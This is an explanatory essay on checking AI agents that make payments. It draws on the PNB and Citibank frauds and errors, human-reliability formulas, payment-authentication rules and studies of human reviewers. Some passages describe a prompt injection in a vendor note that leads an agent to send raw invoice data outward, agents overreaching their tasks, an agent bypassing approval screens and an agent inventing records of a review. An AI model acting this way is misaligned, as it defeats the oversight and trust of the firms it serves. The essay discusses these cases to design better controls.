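Punjab National Bank (PNB), which is majority-owned by the Indian government, disclosed in 2018 that staff at a Mumbai branch had issued fraudulent letters of undertaking. These letters let an importer borrow from a foreign bank by guaranteeing that the issuing bank will repay the loan if the importer doesn't. *The Government of India v Nirav Deepak Modi*, a 2021 extradition judgment from Westminster Magistrates' Court, sets out the proper procedure. The importer applied with its trade documents, and the branch head approved the letter if the importer had enough credit or put up 110% of the amount in cash. The foreign exchange department then notified the foreign bank through SWIFT, the interbank messaging network, and entered the guarantee in PNB's core banking system, where the bank tracked what it might owe.

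The foreign bank paid out on the SWIFT message alone. PNB had not linked SWIFT to its core system, so staff had to make a second entry there by hand. In a Bombay High Court bail order, *Gokulnath Raghu Shetty vs Central Bureau Of Investigation And Anr*, Karnik (2024) recounts the accusation that Gokulnath Shetty, a deputy manager, sent SWIFT messages without making that entry, and that his superiors therefore never learned of the letters.

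The rules did not allow one person to do this. The Indian news site Firstpost reported that every SWIFT entry required a maker, a checker and an authoriser. But a second Firstpost report, which cites court documents and interviews with bank executives, describes passwords that let Shetty, and at least sometimes a more junior official, both send and approve messages. One explanation, from an executive quoted by the broadcaster Astro Awani, was that staff took shortcuts on busy mornings and did each other's work. Shetty also stayed at the branch from 2010 to 2017, although the bank normally rotated its staff.

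The size of the fraud depends on what one counts. PNB first reported eight letters worth 2.8 billion rupees (about $44 million). It then found 150 from 2017, worth 65 billion rupees (about $1 billion), which it had issued to three firms linked to the jeweller Nirav Modi. *Order Below Exhibit No. 517* (Court of Special Judge, CBI, Greater Mumbai, 2025) gives the prosecution's total of 1,214 letters between 2011 and 2017, worth about $3.73 billion. That total overstates the loss, because the firms used new letters to repay earlier borrowing. A companion case, *Gokulnath Raghu Shetty vs. Central Bureau of Investigation* (Bombay High Court, 2024), concerns a further 71 billion rupees and companies linked to another jeweller, Mehul Choksi.

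None of these rulings is a verdict. Modi's lawyers argued that PNB had knowingly given his firms unsecured credit for years. Westminster Magistrates' Court did not accept this, partly because the letters were missing from the core system, but it only had to decide whether Modi had a case to answer.

In August 2016 the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, warned PNB and other banks about a similar fraud elsewhere. It advised them to consider linking SWIFT to their core systems and to require a third approval for large transactions. According to the Court of Special Judge (CBI), Greater Mumbai, PNB's IT department put off the link until a later software upgrade, and the chief executive approved the delay that month. The 150 letters followed between February and May 2017. Meanwhile, PNB had falsely told the central bank that no financial SWIFT message could go out without an entry in the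 core system. A third approval might not have helped much if staff had shared the third approver's password too.

Shetty retired in May 2017. The following January, Modi's firms asked for new letters, and an assistant general manager insisted on full cash backing. The firms replied that they would default on their existing credit unless they got more. Within two weeks of the request, PNB had complained to federal investigators. The scheme had allegedly run since 2011, and it ended soon after the manager refused to issue letters without full backing and was not overruled.

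PNB could have found the fraud much earlier with a basic daily reconciliation of SWIFT messages, according to a Reuters report on the bank's internal investigation (Onmanorama, 2018). Other banks also had weak controls. The Reserve Bank of India (2019) fined 36 banks for failing to follow its directions on SWIFT, and then fined PNB 20 million rupees, roughly $300,000. The failings it found included a lack of extra approvals for large payments, according to Business Standard's *RBI fines 36 state, private banks for non-compliance in SWIFT operations*.

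An AI agent could bypass approval without any dishonesty if its login can reach the payment network by a route that avoids the approval screen. A firm can test for such a route by trying to send a small payment with the agent's login and no approval. It can also match every outgoing payment to a valid approval each day, using the bank's statement instead of the agent's own log.

### The junior approver who never refuses

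One objection is that someone two years into a job will not reject a payment that a director wants, whatever formal rights they have. In the PNB case, for example, an employee in the foreign exchange department took over some of Shetty's work after he retired. She told investigators that her supervisor had passed on a request from Modi's firms to keep issuing letters without core-system entries or full cash backing. Refusing would have meant defying her supervisor.

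Approvers often find it hard to refuse a payment their boss wants made, so the firm has to make it easier for them to raise doubts. It can give them the right to escalate a doubtful payment to someone senior in another reporting line, such as the risk department, with the payment on hold until that person decides. A junior approver then only has to say "I'm not sure", which is much easier than telling a director no.

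Managers should also not be able to hold a good-faith refusal against an approver, even if the payment turns out to be fine. Mistakenly refusing the packaging payment would cost the firm only the late interest, which is worth paying to have an approver who is willing to object. The approver's pay should not depend on how many payments they clear. The main drawbacks of these measures are that they take up senior people's time and slow payments, and the case for them rests more on reasoning about incentives than on measured results.

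A firm can use refusal records to check whether the protection works. In its comments to the Financial Stability Board, JPMorgan Chase recommends reviewing patterns of approval, modification, escalation and override for signs of rubber-stamping. If 1 payment in 100 is wrong and a careful approver catches 80% of the errors, that approver would refuse four of every 500 payments on average and have only about a 2% chance of refusing none. A run of 500 without a refusal is worth investigating, although the agent may just make fewer errors than the firm assumed. A refusal quota would not help, because approvers would meet it by rejecting harmless payments.

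If a firm is unwilling to protect its approvers, it should set the agent's payment limits as though nobody were checking the payments.

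## Giving the approver evidence the AI system did not produce

An approver who is free to refuse still needs a way to tell which payments are wrong. Suppose a fraudster breaks into the packaging supplier's email and sends the manufacturer a copy of the real £18,400 invoice with a different account number. The AI agent reads the invoice, creates the payment and attaches a summary: the amount matches the purchase order, the goods arrived on Tuesday, and the bank details match the invoice. Every statement is true, so the finance manager sees nothing odd and approves a payment to the fraudster.

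The approver could hardly have done better than the agent, because she had only its description of one forged document. A misreading gets through in the same way. If the agent mistakes a customer reference for the account number, the payment entry, the summary and the highlighted extract will all show the same wrong digits. Their agreement doesn't confirm the number, because all three come from the same reading of the invoice.

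The checker therefore needs to know where each piece of information came from. In their review of agent authorisation, Surapani and colleagues distinguish who passed authority to whom from where the content behind an action originated. An approval screen could show the origin of each field. An account number labelled "from an invoice emailed today" should worry the finance manager much more than one labelled "from the supplier record, unchanged since 2023".

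### The arithmetic of a shared mistake

Engineers who study human error have a standard way to estimate how many more errors a checker misses by depending on the maker. It comes from Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (NUREG/CR-1278). The method starts with p, the share of errors that a checker would miss when working independently, and raises it according to how closely the checker's work depends on the maker's. The table assumes that p is 5% and that the maker has made 1,000 errors.

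| Dependence on the maker | Share of the maker's errors that the checker misses | Errors that pass, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | p = 5% | 50 |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 = 9.8% | 98 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 = 18.6% | 186 |
| High | (1 + p)/2 = 52.5% | 525 |
| Complete | 100% | 1,000 |

*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) shows that all five rows follow from one formula, *a* + (1 − *a*)*p*, where *a* is the degree of dependence. One way to read it is that the checker is certain to repeat a share *a* of the maker's errors and checks the rest as if working alone. At moderate dependence, *a* is one seventh, so the checker repeats 143 of the 1,000 errors and misses 5% of the other 857, which is another 43.

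The formula also shows why telling checkers to be more careful can achieve so little. If a highly dependent checker halves their own miss rate from 5% to 2.5%, the number of errors that pass falls only from 525 to about 513. Reducing the dependence from high to low, with the miss rate still at 5%, stops more than 400 of those 525 errors.

The 1980 draft of the handbook, from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, illustrates the levels of dependence with a tax return. If a taxpayer gives a tax preparer a false but believable record of expenses, the preparer cannot catch the error, because the calculation depends completely on that record. If the taxpayer adds up a column and immediately adds it again the same way, the second attempt is highly dependent on the first. Adding from the bottom up the second time reduces the dependence to low, although the taxpayer may still misread a handwritten 3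 as an 8 both times. The draft treats the arithmetic as independent after 24 hours, but the taxpayer will probably misread an ambiguous instruction the same way on both days. Like the tax preparer, a finance manager who reads only the agent's summary cannot catch a believable error in it.

These formulas come from industrial safety, and the payment numbers here are only an illustration. Yang and Park point out that the handbook gave no documented technical basis for its degrees of dependence and recommended revising them, yet analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Their preliminary estimates, from students operating a nuclear plant simulator, range from about 20% to 100% across eight example pairs of actions. Each estimate rests on one or two joint failures among 12 to 16 participants, which is too few to be conclusive. The NRC has developed a newer model of how a first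 failure changes the circumstances of the next action. This evidence is too weak to justify putting 18.6% in a bank's risk report, but the formulas suggest that dependence may matter more than diligence.

NRC guidance on a later method, SPAR-H, is more useful for understanding where dependence comes from. According to the guidance, dependence between larger tasks arises when a mistaken belief persists from one task to the next, and new information from any source can break the link if it corrects the belief. In August 2020, three people at Citibank shared such a belief, and none of the information they looked at corrected it.

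### Three approvals at Citibank

Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them to the lenders. Judge Jesse Furman's February 2021 findings for the federal district court in Manhattan describe what went wrong. The Second Circuit's 2022 appeal ruling, *Citibank v. Brigade Capital Management*, repeats most of his account nearly word for word.

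On 11 August 2020, five of Revlon's lenders were exchanging their shares of its loan for shares in a new one. Revlon owed those five interest up to that day, but for convenience it decided to pay interest to all the lenders, and it sent Citibank enough money to do so. In Flexcube, Citibank's loan software, the easiest and perhaps the only way to make these payments was to enter them as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. Staff would then direct the principal, about $894 million, to an internal "wash account" so that it would not leave the bank.

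Citibank required "six-eye" approval, which is maker-checker with a third person added. The maker, who worked for the Indian outsourcing company Wipro, entered the payment. His team manager, also at Wipro, was the checker. A senior Citibank manager in Delaware gave the final approval.

Flexcube sent money out of the bank by default. According to the district court, Citibank's manual required staff to override this by setting three fields, named "principal", "front" and "fund", to the wash account. The maker, checker and approver all believed that setting the "principal" field was enough. The maker set only that field, the checker passed the entry, and the approver replied that it looked good and that the principal was going to the wash account. Flexcube then displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank. The team expected this because the interest was supposed to leave, and the warning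 did not include an amount.

About $894 million of Citibank's own money went to the lenders, when only the interest, roughly $7.8 million, should have gone.

A third person adds less protection when the three people's errors are dependent, meaning that one person's error makes the next person's more likely. If the checker and the approver each missed 5% of errors independently, only 2.5 of 1,000 maker errors would get past both. If the checker's dependence is low and the approver's is moderate, 18 would. The SPAR-H guidance sets moderate dependence as the usual minimum for a second checker, but only for one who watches over the operator's shoulder. At Citibank, dependence was complete for this particular error. All three men compared the entry with the same wrong idea of how the software worked, so rereading it would not have revealed the error.

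A checker could have caught the error without understanding Flexcube. Revlon had sent enough money to cover the interest, and the outgoing wires totaled more than 100 times that amount. Comparing the two amounts before release would have given the checker evidence that did not depend on anyone's reading of the three fields.

Citibank noticed the next day and asked for the money back. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, according to the law firm Choate (2022), while others refused to return more than $500 million. Those who refused had a strong incentive to keep the money, because Revlon was in such trouble that the loan was trading at 20–30% of its face value. The district court let them keep it, relying on a New York rule that can protect a creditor who receives a mistaken payment of a debt. The Second Circuit vacated that judgment in September 2022, more than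 two years after the payment, because the lenders had notice of the mistake and the loan was not due until three years after they were paid.

### Sources of independent evidence

For a typical supplier payment, the checker can use five kinds of evidence that do not depend on the agent's account.

| Evidence | What the checker does | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original invoice or contract | Opens it from the firm's own document store | Amounts, account numbers and terms that the agent misread or made up | False information in the original |
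| Payee record that the agent cannot edit | Compares the account number with the one on file | Forged invoices and misread account numbers | A record that is already wrong |
| Call to a known number | Asks the supplier which account it uses and what it is owed | False notices of changed bank details | Fraud by the person who answers |
| Recalculation | Works out the amount from quantities and agreed prices, or compares totals in and out | Wrong sums, wrong prices and payments of the wrong size | Wrong inputs, such as goods that never arrived |
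| Checker's own entry of key fields | Types the payee, account and amount from the original before seeing the agent's version | Misreadings that a checker would accept if shown the agent's answer first | False information in the original |

The original document is the easiest evidence to get, but also the easiest to compromise. If the checker opens it through a link in the agent's summary, the agent has chosen which document the checker sees. The approval system should instead retrieve it by invoice number from a store where the agent can read files but not replace them. For a loan, the checker should see the income record as the employer or the applicant's bank supplied it, not the agent's extract. For the importer's hedge, the checker should see the signed supply contract and a market price from a feed that the agent does not use.

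The finance manager could have caught the forged packaging invoice by checking the supplier record, which listed a different account, but not by opening the original invoice. Suppliers do sometimes change banks, so a mismatch is only a reason to find out more. She then has to ring the supplier on a number from the signed contract or an earlier verified record, because a forged invoice usually includes a phone number supplied by the forger. She should ask the clerk who answers to read the account number to her. If she reads out the new number and asks whether it is right, a busy clerk may just say yes.

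Typing in the key fields first makes the checker read the document before the agent's answer can influence them, though it gives them no new source. Software then compares the two entries and shows any difference. If it takes 30 seconds to find and type three fields, doing it for the 3,000 daily payments in the earlier example would take 25 hours a day. A firm would do better to keep it, along with the phone calls, for held exceptions and large payments. Ordinary software without AI can compare account numbers with the supplier record for every payment at almost no cost.

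Other payments made around the same time can also give the approver evidence. The 1980 NRC draft of the handbook has an example in which a technician sets up test equipment wrongly and then uses it to adjust three instruments. It assumes that the technician will adjust the first without question, but that when the second is also slightly out, nine technicians in ten will suspect their own equipment. These figures are judgements rather than measurements, but they suggest grouping payments that rely on the same invoice template or the same recent change. A manager who sees one supplier's bank details change may not question it, but six such changes in a morning should make her suspect the agent or an attack.

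The agent's summary can still be useful. It can point to the clause or delivery that explains an unusual amount, and a checker who reads it last can save some time without relying on it.

### Binding the approval to the exact action

The checker's evidence doesn't support a payment whose details change after approval. Suppose the finance manager confirms the supplier's real account and approves £18,400, and the agent or an intruder then changes the account number. A system that stores only "payment 5512: approved" may still send the money to the new account.

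EU payment law deals with this through dynamic linking, a rule in Article 5 of Commission Delegated Regulation 2018/389. The rule has four main requirements for remote electronic payments that require strong customer authentication, such as online bank transfers.

1. The bank shows the payer the amount and the payee.
2. The payer's authentication produces a code that is specific to that amount and payee.
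3. The bank accepts the code only for the amount and payee that the payer agreed to.
4. Any change to either one makes the code invalid.

If someone changes the account number after the payer approves, the code no longer matches and the bank should reject the payment. For a batch, the code is specific to the total amount and the payees. Under that wording, the code might still match if someone swapped the amounts of two payments in the batch, so a firm may want its own system to lock each amount as well. Dynamic linking may not cover a company's payments, because the regulation exempts some dedicated corporate payment processes if the authorities are satisfied that they are equally secure.

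A firm can apply the same idea to its own approvals. When the checker approves a payment, the system uses the payee, account, amount, currency and date to compute a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if any of these details change. It checks the fingerprint again at release. The firm could also include the payment's purpose and the invoice version, which the EU rule does not require.

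These rules are hard to apply to AI agents. Strong authentication requires at least two elements from something the customer knows (such as a PIN), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a fingerprint). Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) notes that this traditionally assumes a human, and that no current UK or EU rule explicitly covers authentication that a non-human initiates. It suggests giving the agent a token, limited in time and scope, showing that the customer authenticated earlier. Such a token alone seems unlikely to satisfy dynamic linking if the customer authenticated before anyone knew the payee or the amount.

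Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) takes a similar approach with signed mandates, which state what the customer has authorised and carry a digital signature that becomes invalid if anyone alters the text. Davidovic and Tourpe list AP2 among the standards emerging for agent payments. In the version Google announced in September 2025, the process depends on whether the customer is present when the agent buys.

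When the customer is present, an "intent mandate" records the request, for example 500 boxes. The agent finds a seller and puts together an order, and the customer signs a "cart mandate" that fixes the items and the price. This is close to dynamic linking, but it also covers the goods.

If the customer will not be present for the purchase, they sign a detailed intent mandate in advance, for example to buy up to 500 boxes at no more than £2 each before Friday. When the agent finds an offer that meets the conditions, it generates the cart mandate itself. The customer has approved a set of limits but never sees the actual order. This is the preset-limits design described earlier, and calling it customer approval of the purchase would be misleading.

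A valid signature shows that someone with the signing key authorised that exact text, but not that the customer read it or controlled the key at the time. An agent that can operate the customer's unlocked phone may be able to sign for them. The signature also does not show that the seller is genuine, that the boxes exist or that the company needed them. It protects the payment details from alteration, but a customer who has seen only a forged invoice can sign a payment that already names a fraudster's account.

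When the human is absent, the signature also cannot show what the instruction meant. Davidovic and Tourpe give the example of asking an agent to buy the latest book on a topic, on any platform, at the best price. Software can verify that the book cost no more than £30, but it takes judgement to decide whether the agent found the best price or a book on the right topic. Mandates should therefore use conditions that ordinary software can check. A correctly signed payment may still turn out to be wrong, and who bears the loss is a separate legal question.

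### Using a second AI model as the checker

Having a second AI model review the first one's work adds little if both make the same mistakes. A firm that cannot afford enough human checkers may still want to use one, because it can read every invoice in full and does not get tired.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one popular leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with about a third if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more similar errors, which suggests buying the checking model from a different company. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across developers and architectures.

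Goel, Strüber and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable, and that models used as judges favoured models similar to themselves. A reviewing model with that bias would be too lenient towards an agent built on a similar model.

The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not tell a firm how many of its agent's errors a second model would catch. Both studies also used models that developers have since replaced, and tested them on benchmark questions and similar tasks rather than doctored invoices. Newer models make fewer errors on such questions, but if errors became more alike as earlier models improved, a firm has no good reason to assume that the remaining errors are independent.

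The firm can measure this for its own pair of models. It needs a set of payments that the agent got wrong and a set of other known errors, planted by people, of similar difficulty. With Yang and Park's method, the degree of dependence is

a = (m − wk) / (w(1 − k))

where w is the number of agent errors, m the number of those that the second model also missed, and k its miss rate on the planted errors. Suppose the second model misses 5% of the planted errors but 48 of 200 agent errors. Independence would predict 10. The formula gives (48 − 10)/190, or 20%, which is worse than the handbook's moderate level. The firm has to take care with k, because if the planted errors are easier to spot than the agent's own, the result will exaggerate the dependence.

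The information available to the second model probably matters more than who built the model. If both models receive only the same forged invoice, neither can detect that the account number is false, however different their training was. Hidden instructions in an invoice might also manipulate both. A ten-line program that compares the account number with the supplier record would catch the forgery. A second model with its own access to the contract, the supplier record and past payments could find subtler problems, such as a price that does not match the agreed discount.

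A second model is therefore useful as an extra filter that sends doubtful payments to a person. The firm should not count it as the independent checker that maker-checker requires, or cut human checks because of it, until the firm has measured how many of the agent's errors the model misses.

### Recording that a review took place

An audit record that reads "approved, 11:42" shows that someone used the finance manager's login to approve a payment. The record would be the same whether she phoned the supplier first or never opened the invoice.

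Auditors have long dealt with this problem in management review controls, in which a manager examines figures that others have prepared. In *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US-listed companies, told auditors that a sign-off alone gives little or no evidence that a review was effective. They should find out what the reviewer was looking for, how large a difference would have prompted questions, and how the reviewer investigated and resolved differences. They should also test controls over the accuracy and completeness of the reports the reviewer used.

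The alert's point about reports also applies to an agent's summary, because the summary is a report and a careful review of a wrong one achieves nothing. The alert does not govern how a manufacturer approves a supplier payment, since it is about financial reporting and predates AI agents. For the packaging payment, a useful record would hold the following:

1. The exact payment under review, with the payee, account, amount and date, and the fingerprint that ties the decision to them.
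2. The evidence that the checker opened, including the version of each document and the system it came from.
3. The comparison and its result. Here, the account number on the invoice differed from the one on the supplier record.
4. What the checker did about the difference. She rang the number in the contract at 11:20, and the supplier's accounts manager said that they had not changed banks.
5. The decision, the reason, the rule that required the review, and the checker's own login.

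Software can record most of this, including how long each document was open. A payment held for its size, with every field matching, may need no written note. The checker should write one only when something differs, since checkers who must comment on every payment will soon write "checked, OK" each time.

The AI agent should not write the checker's notes. It could produce a convincing account of a phone call that nobody made, and an auditor who read the notes would be relying on the same system the review was meant to check. The firm's phone log would show whether the finance manager made the call.

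## How many errors human reviewers catch

A finance manager's review record can show that she opened the contract and rang the supplier, but not how many wrong payments she approves in a year, because she can't record errors she doesn't notice. Measuring her accuracy requires both the catch rate, which is the share of wrong actions she stops, and the false-refusal rate, which is the share of correct actions she refuses. The catch rate means little on its own because a manager who rejects everything has a perfect one.

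Reviewers can trust a machine too much or too little. Automation bias leads them to accept its output too readily. Psychologists divide this bias into errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong proposal, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Maker-checker is mainly exposed to errors of commission, and exception review to errors of omission. Algorithm aversion leads people to discount a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement.

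### Banking and hiring staff with a fair or a biased AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, rather than students or online volunteers (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). Half worked in banking and half in human resources. Each chose between two applicants 12 times, with the bankers deciding whom to lend to and the human resources professionals deciding whom to hire.

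The applicants were real people. Earlier in 2023, 528 members of the public had added up numbers against the clock, as a stand-in for job performance, and played a game in which they received a loan of 100 points, saw it grow to 300 and sent back as much as they liked. The researchers could therefore score each choice by what the chosen applicant had done. They used the same data to train two kinds of AI model, a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality in its predictions and a "fair" AI that did not. A third of the professionals had no AI, a third saw the fair AI's grades, and a third saw the generic AI's grades with a warning that relying on that AI might lead them to discriminate.

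The professionals followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Bankers who saw the generic AI's advice got back 110 points per loan on average, and bankers with no AI got back 109. Following the generic AI every time would have returned 120. Without AI, bankers' choices were not significantly better than random.

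According to EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's announcement of the results, people were "just as likely" to follow either AI. Mostly, they followed neither. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues concluded that they had seen algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The generic AI's influence was weak, but it still shifted choices against women and Italians.

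A firm that counts overrides as proof of oversight could mistake a high override rate for vigilance. If reviewers override 45% of recommendations regardless of whether they are good, they stop 45% of the bad ones but also reject 45% of the good ones.

The experiment has real limits. The bankers earned an average of €4.40 from it, judged each applicant on six facts, and never learned how their choices turned out. Repaying points in a game is also a weak proxy for repaying a mortgage. The researchers trained and tested the AI on the same 528 people, so the 120 points probably overstate its performance. Choosing between two applicants differs from approving one proposed action, and the evidence on loan officers' overrides in real lending is separate. The study does show that having an experienced professional review an AI's output does not by itself correct that output.

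Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran experiments in which online workers judged loan applicants and criminal defendants with the help of a risk score. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), they varied how they presented the score. Under every version, participants could not tell how accurate the score or their own predictions were, and they did not rely on the score more when it performed better. In a 2021 experiment with 2,140 people, part of which simulated government loans, showing a risk score made participants less willing to lend at a given level of perceived risk, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. A fraud score on a payment screen could similarly lead reviewers to refuse more payments without making their refusals more accurate.

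Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of using it. They also cite cases where oversight worked, such as child-welfare staff who corrected erroneous algorithmic advice.

### People approving an agent's actions

Two experiments from 2026 come closer to maker-checker, because participants had to allow or refuse an AI agent's next action.

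In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 unpaid volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and it then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains.

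| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show what the action would result in | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

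Reviewers caught fewer than half of the unsafe requests with the plainest prompt and about three quarters with the best screen. Most of the gain came from showing them the evidence. Rearranging it may have helped further, but with 20 people per screen, the difference between the last two rows could be chance. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests on both of those screens.

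The better screens made people slower and slightly more likely to refuse legitimate requests. For an agent that enters 3,000 payments a day, the 17-second difference between the first and last rows would add about 14 hours of checking daily.

Hossain and colleagues also tested software that tracked where each file's contents came from. It caught 107 of 120 violations in scripted test cases. This seems to support having software handle the checks it can decide and leaving the rest to people, although the software did much worse when part of the agent's activity went unrecorded.

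In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of email, travel and small purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading recent bank transactions. The 34 participants who had to approve or reject every action let through 40.3% of the actions that overreached. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

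That percentage includes both serious and harmless actions. Thirty of the 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight, which few people would mind. Without that action, the share falls to about 32%. Some participants may also have wanted the lounge pass. In finance, approving a payment depends less on personal preference, because whether an invoice is genuine is a question of fact.

A second group saw only the ten actions that an AI model had passed to them, seven of which were overreach. This is essentially exception review with an unusually good filter, yet participants still approved 46.1% of the overreach. A third group wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreach that those rules referred to them. People who chose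 "never" did not see those prompts, so the comparison with the other groups isn't clean, but the result is still a warning to firms that regard "ask a person" as the cautious setting. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, which suggests that reviewers' own assessments are a poor measure of how well they are doing.

Neither experiment used trained financial staff or real money. In both, wrong actions were far more common than they would be in a working payments queue.

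### What approval rates can and cannot show

Coding agents ask their users for permission to run commands or edit files many times a day, so they produce far more approval data than financial agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 93% user approval rate for permission prompts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let the coding agent Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users who had several hundred sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. Some of them had evidently moved from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. That may be a sensible way to supervise code, but interrupting an agent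 doesn't stop a payment it has already sent.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but after many similar requests "stopped caring". Another, with three hours to deliver, let the agent generate everything and tested it afterwards. About three quarters said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely. The participants were volunteers describing their own habits, so the true level of care is probably lower.

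*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems involving AI agents and users' files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt had shown a command without making clear what it would do to the files.

Some of this also applies to finance. A checker reviewing her two-hundredth similar payment before the bank's cut-off faces the same repetition and time pressure as the programmer with three hours left.

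Approving a coding agent's actions differs from approving payments in other ways too. The programmer usually gave the agent its task and is now approving its steps, a combination that a payments firm should forbid. Code normally has a saved earlier version and a set of tests, so a careless approval is often easy to undo. Many coding prompts concern harmless actions, such as reading a file, that a bank would never send to a checker. The programmer can also turn the prompts off, which a payments checker shouldn't be able to do. The 93% figure therefore doesn't predict how a finance manager will behave. Traders dismissing warnings on their screens are a closer comparison.

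The 93% approval rate, like the Lloyds figures, could come from good proposals or from poor checking, so we can't conclude from it that programmers are careless.

Suppose two checkers each review 10,000 payments, of which 100 are wrong. The first catches 90 of the wrong ones and mistakenly refuses 10 good ones. The second catches 10 and mistakenly refuses 90 good ones. Both refuse 100 payments and approve 99%, but 10 wrong payments get past the first checker and 90 get past the second. The firm can't tell which checker is more accurate until it finds out which refusals were right and what happened to the payments that went through.

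### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People miss things more often when the things they are searching for are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the standard demonstration, *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, participants looked for a tool in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when 1 in 100 did. The tools were no harder to see when they were rare, but people who seldom found one gave up looking sooner and came to expect that there would be none.

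If payment checkers behave similarly, a more accurate AI agent will make its checker worse at catching errors. If Wolfe's percentages applied to payments, an agent that got 10% of 10,000 payments wrong would make 1,000 errors, and the checker would miss 160 of them. A better agent that got only 1% wrong would make 100 errors, and the checker would miss 30. The firm would still be much better off, but the number of wrong payments leaving it would fall only by a factor of about five, while the agent's errors fell by a factor of ten. A manager who assumed that the checker would still miss 16% of errors would expect 16 wrong payments instead of 30.

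The firm also pays more for each error caught. At £2 each, the 10,000 checks cost £20,000 with either agent, which is about £24 per error caught with the first agent and about £286 with the second. It may then be reasonable to stop checking small payments individually. It would be dangerous to raise the agent's payment limit because it is so accurate and rely on the checker to stop the bigger mistakes, since the checker's catch rate has just fallen.

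These percentages come from people looking briefly at pictures, so they are not suitable for forecasting error rates at a payments desk. Some of the misses may have been hasty key presses. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that the effect largely disappeared in a similar task when people could correct their last answer, which slightly supports a delay between approval and release. The effect persisted in later experiments with harder searches, and Wolfe and other colleagues also found it in newly trained airport screeners. Comparing two account numbers is a more definite task than scanning a cluttered image, so the effect may be weaker for that check and stronger when a checker is asked whether anything looks wrong.

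The effect also means that catch rates are probably lower in real work than in the agent experiments. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, and they expect habituation to be the main risk when violations are rare.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

The most obvious remedy is to limit how many cases a reviewer handles. US rules, for example, allow a laboratory technician to examine at most 100 cervical smear slides in 24 hours. No experiment has established a comparable limit for checking AI-prepared payments, so a firm has to find its own by watching whether the catch rate falls late in a shift. When a reviewer reaches the limit, the agent has to slow down or the firm has to bring in another checker. Otherwise the remaining payments will go out unchecked or someone will rush the checks. A cap probably isn't enough by itself. In Yan's experiment, people who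 saw 10 prompts were no better at catching the overreach than people who saw 18, although both numbers are tiny compared with a day's work in a payments office.

Another remedy is to make the reviewer record a judgement before seeing the AI's. A credit officer would grade the application first, then see the model's grade and explain any difference. *To Trust or to Think* (Zana Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested this and similar devices with 199 participants choosing healthy substitutes for ingredients in meals. The devices reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did, but participants disliked the most effective ones most. These devices address automation bias, but the bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had the opposite problem. Someone who has just committed to a grade may defend it against a better one. A firm should therefore check whether reviewers resolve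 the differences correctly, not just whether they disagree with the AI more often.

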